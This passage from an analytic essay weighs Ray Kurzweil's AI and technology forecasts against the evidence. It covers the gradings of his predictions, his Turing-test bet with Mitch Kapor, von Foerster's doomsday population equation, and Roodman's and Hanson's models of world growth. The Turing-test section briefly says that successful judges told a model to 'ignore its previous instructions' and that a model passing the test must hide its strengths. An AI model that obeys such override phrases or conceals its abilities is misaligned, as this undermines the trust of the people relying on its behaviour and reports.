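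The predicted date depends more on the doubling time than on the brain estimate. The estimate for one brain is about 23 doublings above the curve's value in 2000. With one doubling a year, $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in 2023, as Kurzweil predicted. With one every sixteen months, that happens around 2031, and with one every two years, around 2046. A doubling time of two years instead of one therefore delays the date by 23 years, which is more than the delay from a thousandfold error in the brain estimate at any of the speeds in the table.

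This calculation assumes that hardware is what holds AI back. Human-level AI needs both hardware and software, so it arrives on the later of two dates, and the curve gives only the hardware date. If the software took until 2070 however cheap computing became, it would make no difference whether the hardware was ready in 2023 or 2046. The calculation is robust to errors about the brain, but its date could be much too early if the software depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

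### The knee and the milestones

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", and in 2024 that we had entered its "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. But the location of the bend depends on the graph's scale. When Modis drew one exponential four times with different vertical scales, the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. On a chart that ends today, the bend always seems to have just happened. If the quantity doubles every year, seven-eighths of the curve's height comes from the last three years, whether the chart ends in 2005 or in 2024. The graph's scale doesn't affect Kurzweil's dates, because they depend on where the curve crosses a threshold, but it does mean that the bend is no reason to think the present is special.

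Modis then used the knee to estimate how much growth a trend has left. An S-curve has a ceiling, so he asked how close to it a process is when people start to call its growth explosive. Using world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip, he estimated 3% to 28% of the ceiling, and concluded that any trend with a knee has less than a hundredfold growth left. The argument is weak because it rests on three examples and a starting point that he had just called subjective. It has also failed for computing power per dollar. If the knee came in 2005, as Kurzweil said, later growth should have stayed below a hundredfold, but by Kurzweil's figures it had passed 11,000-fold by 2024.

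Modis also criticized a chart that Kurzweil called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events in the history of life and technology by how long ago each happened and how long passed before the next one. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The events fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The chart matters to Kurzweil because it extends the law beyond computers. He holds that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

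Someone who chooses which events to plot can also choose the pattern they form, and Kurzweil anticipated this objection. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same line.

Modis had collected these lists for two of his own articles. One consisted of his own guesses. Another had reached him without dates, so he filled them in himself. These two lists relied heavily on the remaining twelve, one of which came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others. Modis had pointed out in his articles that two of the lists were not independent, but Kurzweil presented all fifteen as separate.

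Even fifteen independent lists could share a bias. Modis suggested in 2012 that recent events might seem crowded together because people remember more of them than of older ones. If everyone who compiles such a list names about three events between 10 and 100 years ago, three between 100 and 1,000, and so on, the gaps between events will grow in proportion to their age, and the chart will show a straight line. A scholar who compiled a list this way in 1500 would have drawn the same line, but it would have pointed to 1500.

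The chart is also a poor basis for forecasts. Modis fitted an exponential to 28 milestones distilled from the lists, and the fit predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022. Writing in 2012, he could see no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone. This leaves the claim that technology as a whole is accelerating without its main evidence, but it doesn't affect Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he calculated without the chart.

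### The economic objection

If technology in general were accelerating, economists ought to be able to measure it. The economist John Quiggin mocked Kurzweil's book in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) and was especially unimpressed by its claims about biotechnology. His review, first posted as *Singularity draft review* (2005), described Kurzweil's claim as one of "fundamental, and almost instantaneous" change in what it means to be human. He saw little need to revise the review when he reposted it as *Singularity review repost* (2012).

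The economic difficulty is that growth in computing power does not produce equal growth in economic output. When computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, the same amount of computing costs 59% of what it did a year earlier. A firm that spends 2% of its budget on computing can therefore cut its total costs by 0.8%. The next year's saving will be smaller unless the firm finds new work for computers to do. Computing can become thousands of times cheaper while the economy grows at its usual pace. Growth will speed up only if computers take over a growing share of the work.

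William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, devised a test of this in 2015. *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (2018) describes his reasoning that a singularity would have to follow a period in which automation replaced more and more labour and productivity rose faster and faster. Productivity growth had instead been sluggish for a long time, which is good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in 2015. It is weaker evidence about what would happen once machines could do nearly all work, because until then the tasks that still need people limit productivity growth. It is also more relevant to Kurzweil's 2045 forecast than to his 2029 one, since a machine could match human abilities some years before the productivity figures showed it.

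### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the software half of the argument in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their case that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require scientific progress to accelerate massively, and Allen and Greaves expected it to slow.

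They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they observe that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need. The brain is an extreme case, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer consists of billions of identical transistors. Even a perfect map of the brain would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, whose complete anatomy would not tell an engineer how the parts work together in flight. In Kurzweil's model, the brake means that gaining knowledge takes more effort as knowledge accumulates.

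Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain cannot be that complicated. He argued that the genome contains the brain's design and, without repetitions, comes to about 50 million bytes, far too few to specify trillions of separate parts. His argument does show that the brain must reuse a limited number of patterns. But the genome's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to work out what the genome produces, because even a short computer program can behave in ways that nobody can foresee.

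Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, questioned whether understanding was necessary, since people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. His objection was right, though the progress did not come from the brain scans he had in mind.

### After deep learning

Engineers took Allen's third route and built something from scratch. Deep learning uses artificial neural networks made of many layers of simple units. A training program feeds the network examples and adjusts the strengths of its connections until its answers improve. Nobody has to write down the rules for recognising a face or translating a sentence, or find out how the brain does it. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that the method's advantage is letting people solve problems "without understanding them".

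The history of these networks is the best evidence for Kurzweil's view that hardware was the constraint. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built a one-layer network that could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that more layers would solve the problem, though he had not yet tried it. Networks with many layers needed far more computing power and data than anyone had. Kurzweil estimates that computing per dollar increased 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and these networks began to work half a century after Rosenblatt suggested adding layers.

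Kurzweil was therefore right that cheap computing would matter enormously, and Allen and Greaves were wrong to expect that the difficulty of neuroscience would hold AI back. But Kurzweil had called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario" for obtaining the software, and engineers obtained it another way. If human-level AI does arrive around 2029, his argument will deserve less credit than the date alone would suggest, because it was partly wrong about how the software would be developed.

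Computing power was not enough by itself either. Kurzweil reports that by 2023 Google's A3 cloud hardware could do about 2.6 × 10^19 operations a second, some 1,300 times his 2001 estimate for a brain, but human-level AI did not appear with it. The comparison is loose, since an operation on a chip is not equivalent to a signal crossing a connection between neurons, but it does show a gap in the original calculation, which included the price of a machine that could run a mind and left out the cost of training one. A network learns by processing enormous amounts of data, which can take far more computing than answering a question afterwards.

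Falling computing prices also account for less of the recent progress than Kurzweil's chart implies. Genewein and colleagues estimate a ten-billionfold increase in effective compute over ten years from better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms combined. Better hardware alone would give a 58-fold increase, or about a sixth of the doublings.

Kurzweil's 2001 model treated rising spending as a cause of better computers, but AI companies have also spent more to buy more computers. Growth from such purchases has a much nearer limit than the one physics sets on computation. A $1 billion budget that grew 2.5-fold each year, the rate in the same estimates, would reach $9.5 trillion in a decade.

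## How many of Kurzweil's dated predictions came true?

Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book also describes everyday life in 2009 and 2019, so we can now check how well he forecast nearer and smaller changes. Kurzweil says that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were right. Other graders have given him between 7% and 42%, depending on which predictions they graded and how strictly.

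### The gradings

Kurzweil graded himself twice in 2010. In January the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong, and Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. By his count, 89 were "entirely correct", 13 were "essentially correct" because they would come true within a few years, three were partly correct, two were about ten years off and one was wrong. The science journalist John Rennie reported the reply in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) and put the score at 94.4%. Later that year Kurzweil published a full report, in which he counted 147 predictions and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. The figure of 86% combines the first two groups.

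Stuart Armstrong, who had also analysed the 95 timeline predictions, asked outside volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided them into 172 statements, which the volunteers marked as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine people took part, but only one graded the whole list, and a typical statement received about three grades. Of all grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher grades, with 30% true and 57% false.

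In 2020 Armstrong did the same with 105 statements about 2019. 34 people gave 3,078 grades, about 29 for each statement, and 24 of them graded every statement. Of the grades, 12% were true, 12% weakly true, 10% impossible to decide, 15% weakly false and slightly more than half false, so Kurzweil's predictions for twenty years ahead were less accurate than those for ten.

The strictest published grading, from 2022, covers a Wikipedia list of predictions from several of Kurzweil's books. His business partner Peter Diamandis had cited that list in support of the 86% figure. Four of the 59 gradable predictions were true exactly as written. Counting three more that arguably belong makes it seven of 62.

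| Grader | Predictions | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |
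| Strictest reading, 2022 | 59 for various years | 7% | – | 93% |

The 2020 volunteers agreed with one another moderately well. If true counts as 1 and false as 5, the standard deviation of the grades for a statement averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the graders said true and half said false. The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, all of which they marked false. Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did especially badly here, since he had expected it to be convincing and commonplace by 2019.

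These percentages are shares of all the grades, not of the predictions. The strict grader of 2022 complained that people quote the 12% of "true" grades as if 12% of the statements had come true, when only three of the 105 had an average grade that rounds to "true". That is correct, but graders must agree almost unanimously for a statement to get such an average. Only 32 statements had an average that rounds to "false" (4.5 or more), even though half of all the grades were "false". Still, three clear hits against 32 clear misses is a worse result for Kurzweil than the pooled percentages suggest.

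### Wording, obviousness and lateness

Kurzweil and his graders counted his predictions for 2009 differently, arriving at 108, 147 or 172, and the choice of count affects the score. He wrote that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and then that "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." Armstrong's list treated these as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored one out of two, although intelligent roads had not arrived. Dividing the text finely can also lower his score. When several statements depend on the same failed technology, as with virtual reality, each counts as a separate failure.

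Strict grading can also obscure a forecast's value. For 2019 Kurzweil predicted that "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use." Neural networks were in wide use by then, but genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions to a problem, were much less important, so the strict grader marked the sentence false. Yet it was among the book's most valuable forecasts about AI, because few people in 1999 expected neural networks to matter so much.

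Kurzweil, by contrast, interprets his own predictions generously. He had written that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated speech, and he defended this by pointing to smartphone apps released at the end of that year, though he conceded that one could quibble over how common their use was. He had also predicted displays built into eyeglasses, and he said that some existed and that he had never claimed they would be "the majority, or even common". Rennie objected that Kurzweil accuses his critics of reading him too literally but then relies on his exact words to defend himself.

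Rennie's best example is from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." Taken literally, the prediction was false. Kurzweil meant that small processors in phones, cars and clothes would take over much of the computer's work, and that did happen. But BlackBerry phones and pocket computers were on sale by then, so on this reading the prediction had already come true when he made it.

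Obvious predictions are a more general problem. Armstrong told the 2020 volunteers to judge accuracy alone, and gave "People will breathe oxygen" as an example of a statement to mark true. Kurzweil's list contains nothing that easy, but it includes the wide use of cochlear implants, which surgeons were already fitting in 1999 and which then spread slowly and steadily. A correct prediction of this kind is no evidence for accelerating returns. If the correct predictions are mostly the cautious ones, we can't excuse the errors as the result of boldness.

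Kurzweil's admirers often cite his 1990 forecast that portable computers would become gateways to international networks of libraries and information services. The number of people with Internet access grew from about two million that year to 124 million by 2000. Rennie replied that the French were already living this way. Their government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up numbers, buy tickets and flirt with strangers. Kurzweil still deserves some credit, because American newspapers were then reporting that the idea had flopped in the United States. He also made a precise prediction in 1990, one that was open to doubt, that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000. Deep Blue did so in 1997.

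Armstrong thought even the lower of the two scores, 30% and 42%, was much better than chance, and he called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". His criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is better supported than his praise of the forecasting, because nobody knows how many predictions on such a varied list would come true by chance, and neither exercise had a comparison group. One of Armstrong's readers suggested asking ordinary people in advance which of Kurzweil's new predictions they believed, then checking ten years later whether he had done better than they had.

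The last kind of dispute is about predictions that came true late. Kurzweil said that three-dimensional chips, with circuits stacked in layers, would be common by 2009, and in 2010 he insisted that they were. Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of other chips by 2015. The two men agreed that the technology was spreading, and phones and laptops now store their data in stacked memory. Whether a delay of several years matters depends on what the forecast is for. Kurzweil has said that he began studying trends because technology businesses so often fail through bad timing, and an investor who had relied on his dates would repeatedly have been too early.

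### Did he do better on software?

A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded some of the predictions suggested that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. The table compares this claim with examples of his predictions for 2009 and 2019, which are not a random sample.

| Prediction | Kind | Due | At the deadline | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
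| Telephones that translate speech are common | Software | 2009 | False | Ordinary phones can do it |
| People dictate most of what they write | Software | 2009 | False | False |
| People deal with computers mainly through assistants with a chosen personality | Software | 2019 | False | Partly true |
| Three-dimensional chips are common | Hardware | 2009 | False | True |
| People typically have a dozen networked computers on or around their bodies | Hardware | 2009 | False | False |
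| Carbon nanotubes have replaced silicon | Hardware | 2019 | False | False |
| Cables between computers and their accessories have almost vanished | Hardware | 2019 | False | False |
| People with spinal injuries walk with nerve stimulation and robotic aids | Medicine | 2019 | True of very few | True of few |

The suggestion holds for what Kurzweil thought would happen but not for when. The software predictions did no better by their deadlines than the others in this table, but they did better afterwards. Speech recognition and translation improved greatly once deep learning began to work in the 2010s, and chatbots have since made it normal to use plain language with a computer, although most people still type rather than speak. Nanotube computers are no closer to replacing silicon than they were in 2019.

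One reason may be that a better program can reach a billion existing phones within weeks, while new hardware needs factories and customers who want to wear it. When forecasting what form computers would take, Kurzweil often assumed that people would adopt whatever engineers could make small enough, but most people did not want computers built into their earrings.

Kurzweil expected that by 2019 most contact between teachers and students, and most meetings, would take place at a distance. Both predictions were wrong for 2019 but came true within months because of the pandemic, which he had not foreseen. The technology had been good enough for years, and many people went back to meeting in person when the danger passed.

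Kurzweil's medical forecasts, including those about life expectancy, have fared worst, though he hedged one about cancer. In one chapter he talks with an imaginary woman from the future, who tells him that new drugs have "eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer". He replies that he had not been willing to make that prediction. Cancer is still a major killer, so a grader has to decide whether to count a forecast that he gave to a fictional character.

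### The bet with Mitch Kapor

One of Kurzweil's forecasts will be settled by the rules of a bet, so nobody will have to interpret his prose to grade it. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money will go to a charity the winner names. The rules, published in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), are much more demanding than most versions of the test.

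A session includes at least three trials. In each trial, three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with every one of four candidates, one computer and three people. Each judge then says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A committee of three chooses the judges and the human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one place on it, and those two members choose the third.

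The ranking is the harder part. Suppose the computer is so good that the judges can only guess, and each judge labels exactly one of the four candidates a machine. Each judge then picks the computer one time in four, so it fools at least two of the three judges in 84% of trials. But it has only an even chance of ranking in the top two, apart from ties, which count in its favour, so even a perfect imitator could fail a trial through bad luck.

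Computers now pass shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had students and paid online participants chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. They analysed 1,023 of these games. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it had instructions to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and in 36% when it had only a basic instruction to seem human. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included to check that they were paying attention, in 23% of its games.

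Alan Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on programs that imitate particular individuals, points out that this prediction was separate from the test. People sometimes mistake it for the pass mark. The paper also stresses that the results depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. That matters less for the bet, because its rules allow every candidate to invent a life story.

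The length of the conversation matters more. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe a test they ran in Finnish with no time limit. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had been trained on much less Finnish than English and spoken Finnish differs so much from written Finnish. In 36 games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Many judges took slang and missing commas as signs of a person, and those who relied on language were wrong more often than right. Questions about memories and feelings worked better.

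This is closer to the conditions of the bet but still very different from them. Each judge asked only about five questions, because the judges were also answering someone else's questions. With 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges who can spot the human two times in three. Under the bet's rules, judges will have two hours with each candidate, and Kapor's side will have a say in choosing people who know what to ask. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the most successful questioners said something bizarre to see how the other party would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions, but few participants thought to do either. In an earlier test among rock climbers, Segersven found that a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

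To pass the test, a strong model must also hide its strengths for two hours, appearing ignorant or slow where a person would be. Some of Jones and Bergen's participants correctly identified the human because that person did not know something that any AI would know. Hiding such strengths has little to do with intelligence, so failing the test in 2029 would be weak evidence that AI had not reached human level, and passing it would not prove that a machine could do all the intellectual work that people do.

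The bet is still open. Kurzweil did not try to claim it in 2014, when the promoters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed a Turing test. He found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 524 people together gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass under the bet's rules in time for Kurzweil to win.

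### A date that has not moved

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive in 2029. He bet money on that date in 2002 and, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, repeated it in his 2005 book. A Hungarian news report from September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, said he still held to it. The date is three years away, so the prediction is not yet settled.

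People already misremember how Kurzweil arrived at his 2029 date. In *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, Orf (2026) writes that Kurzweil expected human-level AI once computers could perform a trillion operations a second, and that he predicted they would reach that speed in 2029. That can't be right, because in his 1999 book Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2009.

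Kurzweil's record on smaller predictions gives some reason to doubt the 2029 date. After the 2020 grading, readers discussed whether everything he predicts comes ten years late or takes twice as long as he says. For a forecast made in 1999 for 2029, the first rule gives 2039 and the second gives 2059. Neither rule describes his record well, since some of his predictions came true on time and others show no sign of coming true. His late predictions have also caught up most in language, which is the ability the Turing test measures. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are therefore better evidence about 2029 than his errors about nanotubes and virtual reality.

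Kurzweil now speaks of part of the goal as already achieved. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he said that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done", but he did not mention 2029.

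## What happens when history is fitted to a curve that reaches infinity?

Kurzweil had to choose a threshold for the Singularity, but a forecaster who fits a hyperbola to historical data can use the date when the curve reaches infinity. In the best-known forecast of this kind, world population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and world population is about 8.3 billion. A later curve, fitted to world economic output, reaches infinity in 2047.

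### The doomsday equation

Suppose that a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, *N*. Its absolute growth is then proportional to the square of its size: d*N*/d*t* = *aN*², where *a* is a constant. The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/*N*, which changes at the rate −(d*N*/d*t*)/*N*² = −*a*. It therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date *D*. So 1/*N* = *a*(*D* − *t*), and

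*N* = 1/(*a*(*D* − *t*)).

The population *N* becomes infinite when 1/*N* reaches zero. Until then, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half the time left.

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) gave a reason human numbers might grow like this. Most animals compete with one another for food, so crowding slows their growth and produces an S-curve. People can communicate and cooperate. In game-theory terms, this makes them a single player against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. The mathematician Sarah Hart explained the same idea to a BBC audience in November 2026. Bacteria with unlimited food grow exponentially, Hart (2026) wrote in *News just in*, but people can also think. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

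The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They used least squares to find the date, the scale and the exponent that fitted best. The result was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.990.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost the simple hyperbola. Its typical error was only 7%. The table compares its results with rounded estimates of the actual population, in billions.

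| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, writes that the formula was right until the 1990s. In fact, population was ahead of it for most of that time. The mathematician Brad Willms made the same point about 1994, halfway to doomsday, in the abstract of a talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

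The close match in the early 1990s makes the formula look more accurate than it was, because the actual growth rate had departed from it long before. The formula sets annual growth at 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, which gives 1.7% in 1968 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Population first rose above the curve and then slowed down, and the two lines happened to cross about 25 years after the peak.

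### The joke and the margin of error

The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November. A hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so even a perfect fit could not have identified a single day to two decimal places. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), explained that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke.

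The paper gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. That period has not ended, but the forecast has plainly failed because the equation stopped applying. The margin covers only how far errors in the 24 estimates might shift the date if the equation is correct. It doesn't include the chance that the equation would stop applying.

Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, so the researchers thought that by 1960 it was possible to come within about ten. The predictions were converging on an event that did not take place. The formula also fails when run backwards because, as the researchers pointed out, it puts the first human being about 200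 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### Why the curve broke

According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), the pattern ended when rising output stopped increasing the population, even though new ideas continued to raise output. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, and better farming mainly led to more people. Over the last century or so, families in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen for many. Some economists think new technology increased the demand for education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

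Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, but the paper ends by discussing how to bring the birth rate down. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady. It would have to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. They mentioned suggestions such as legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

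A more flexible equation can describe the change after the fact. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, make the growth rate proportional to e^(*KN*). If *K* is positive, growth accelerates to infinity, and if it is negative, growth slows. The equation fits 12,000 years of population history only if *K* changes along the way, most recently from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970. They warn that a return to accelerating growth could bring a new doomsday as early as 2053. The equation doesn't determine when *K* changes, so someone using it in 1960 would have had no more warning of the slowdown than von Foerster had.

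Most people who wrote about the date in 2026 treated it as a curiosity. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) called the estimate "dead wrong" and noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates. Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, objected in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the paper was meant to show, tongue in cheek, that such growth could not last and that people should curb it before the planet's limits did. The paper's subtitle supports him, since it predicts an infinite population only if growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years. Some readers in 1960 missed this condition too, including TIME, which introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race".

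The paper's forecast was conditional, and its condition failed, so the forecast was never tested. Its formula predicted population well for about forty years, but by 2020 it was off by a factor of more than three.

### Roodman's model of the world economy

Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked whether economic output might still follow the curve that population had stopped following. The technical version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), was not posted to the preprint server arXiv until May 2026. It uses data on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, measured in 1990 dollars. The series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

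Von Foerster's curve was smooth, but history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman therefore used stochastic calculus, a branch of mathematics that economists use to model share prices, in which a random shock arrives at every instant. Put informally, his equation is

growth rate = *sy*^*B* + *δ* + *ε*.

Here *y* is gross world product, *s* is a constant, *δ* is a steady gain or loss that does not depend on size, and *ε* is the random shock. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks, and if it is positive, larger economies grow faster. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold.

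He then ran the fitted model many times from 10,000 BCE, generating an alternative history each time. In one of the first twenty runs, output exploded by 3000 BCE, perhaps because of an early invention such as the wheel. In others, it still had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median year of explosion was 1527. When he started the runs from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

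Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, he calculated the chance of never reaching it as 1 in 10^69. Like von Foerster's margin of error, that figure is valid only if the equation continues to apply.

Roodman also tested where the equation fails. He refitted the model using only the data before a given date, then checked where the next actual figure fell within the range of predictions. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so growth in the industrial era was faster than earlier history suggested. The four figures since 1990 were all low in the predicted range. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly across the range, without these runs of high and low figures.

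Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, partly because people need time to adopt an innovation, whereas in the equation each one spreads around the world instantly. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model stops being accurate sometime before that point, and that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. When he added to the model natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then crashed.

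### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson read much the same history as periods of steady growth separated by jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product going back two million years. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%.

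He preferred a version that combines three exponentials with a formula that lets each switch be sudden or gradual. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new, the total is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the total is an ordinary sum. Higher values make the switch sharper, and values near zero make it very slow. The fit gave an *a* of 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which helped farming as well as replacing it.

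| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode arrives with a similar jump in growth rate, the economy will double every one to three weeks. Hanson included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode to get a third ratio, but three ratios are still very few to extrapolate from. His estimates of when the next mode would arrive are even less precise, ranging from 1976 to 2120 depending on which earlier mode he used and how he measured its length.

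World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and in his preferred model that time should have been falling towards 6.3 years as industry took over. By Roodman's figures, the doubling from 2000 took 19 years. Hanson's own test also favoured the simpler model, a sum of four exponentials. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the simpler model gave 35-fold growth over the twentieth century and his preferred model gave 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold.

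The general idea of modes has held up better than that particular fit. Roodman's chart shows the agricultural and industrial revolutions as small deviations from a single line, but his own test shows that growth in the nineteenth century broke with what came before. Long periods of steady growth are also expected under Hanson's approach but anomalous on a hyperbola. Both approaches allow for another acceleration, but they differ on whether it should already have begun.

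### How much the ancient data can tell us

Both studies depend on estimates of output for times when nobody measured it. Scholars have some evidence, such as censuses from ancient China and Rome. But Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures are widely used, jokingly admitting that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Since people lived near subsistence for most of history, researchers estimate early output largely by multiplying population by a roughly constant income per person. For most of its length, Roodman's economic series therefore rises roughly in proportion to population, so its good fit to a hyperbola is much less independent of von Foerster's population fit than it looks.

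The recent data are far better than the older data, but they fit the curve worst. Output per person in the United States has grown very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. Roodman included the last two centuries in his data, but his equation calculates growth from the size of the economy and doesn't separately account for how fast it has been growing lately. Without the shocks and *δ*, the equation gives a growth rate of 1/(0.55 × the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity). In 2019, with 28 years left, that was 6.5%, while actual growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7%.

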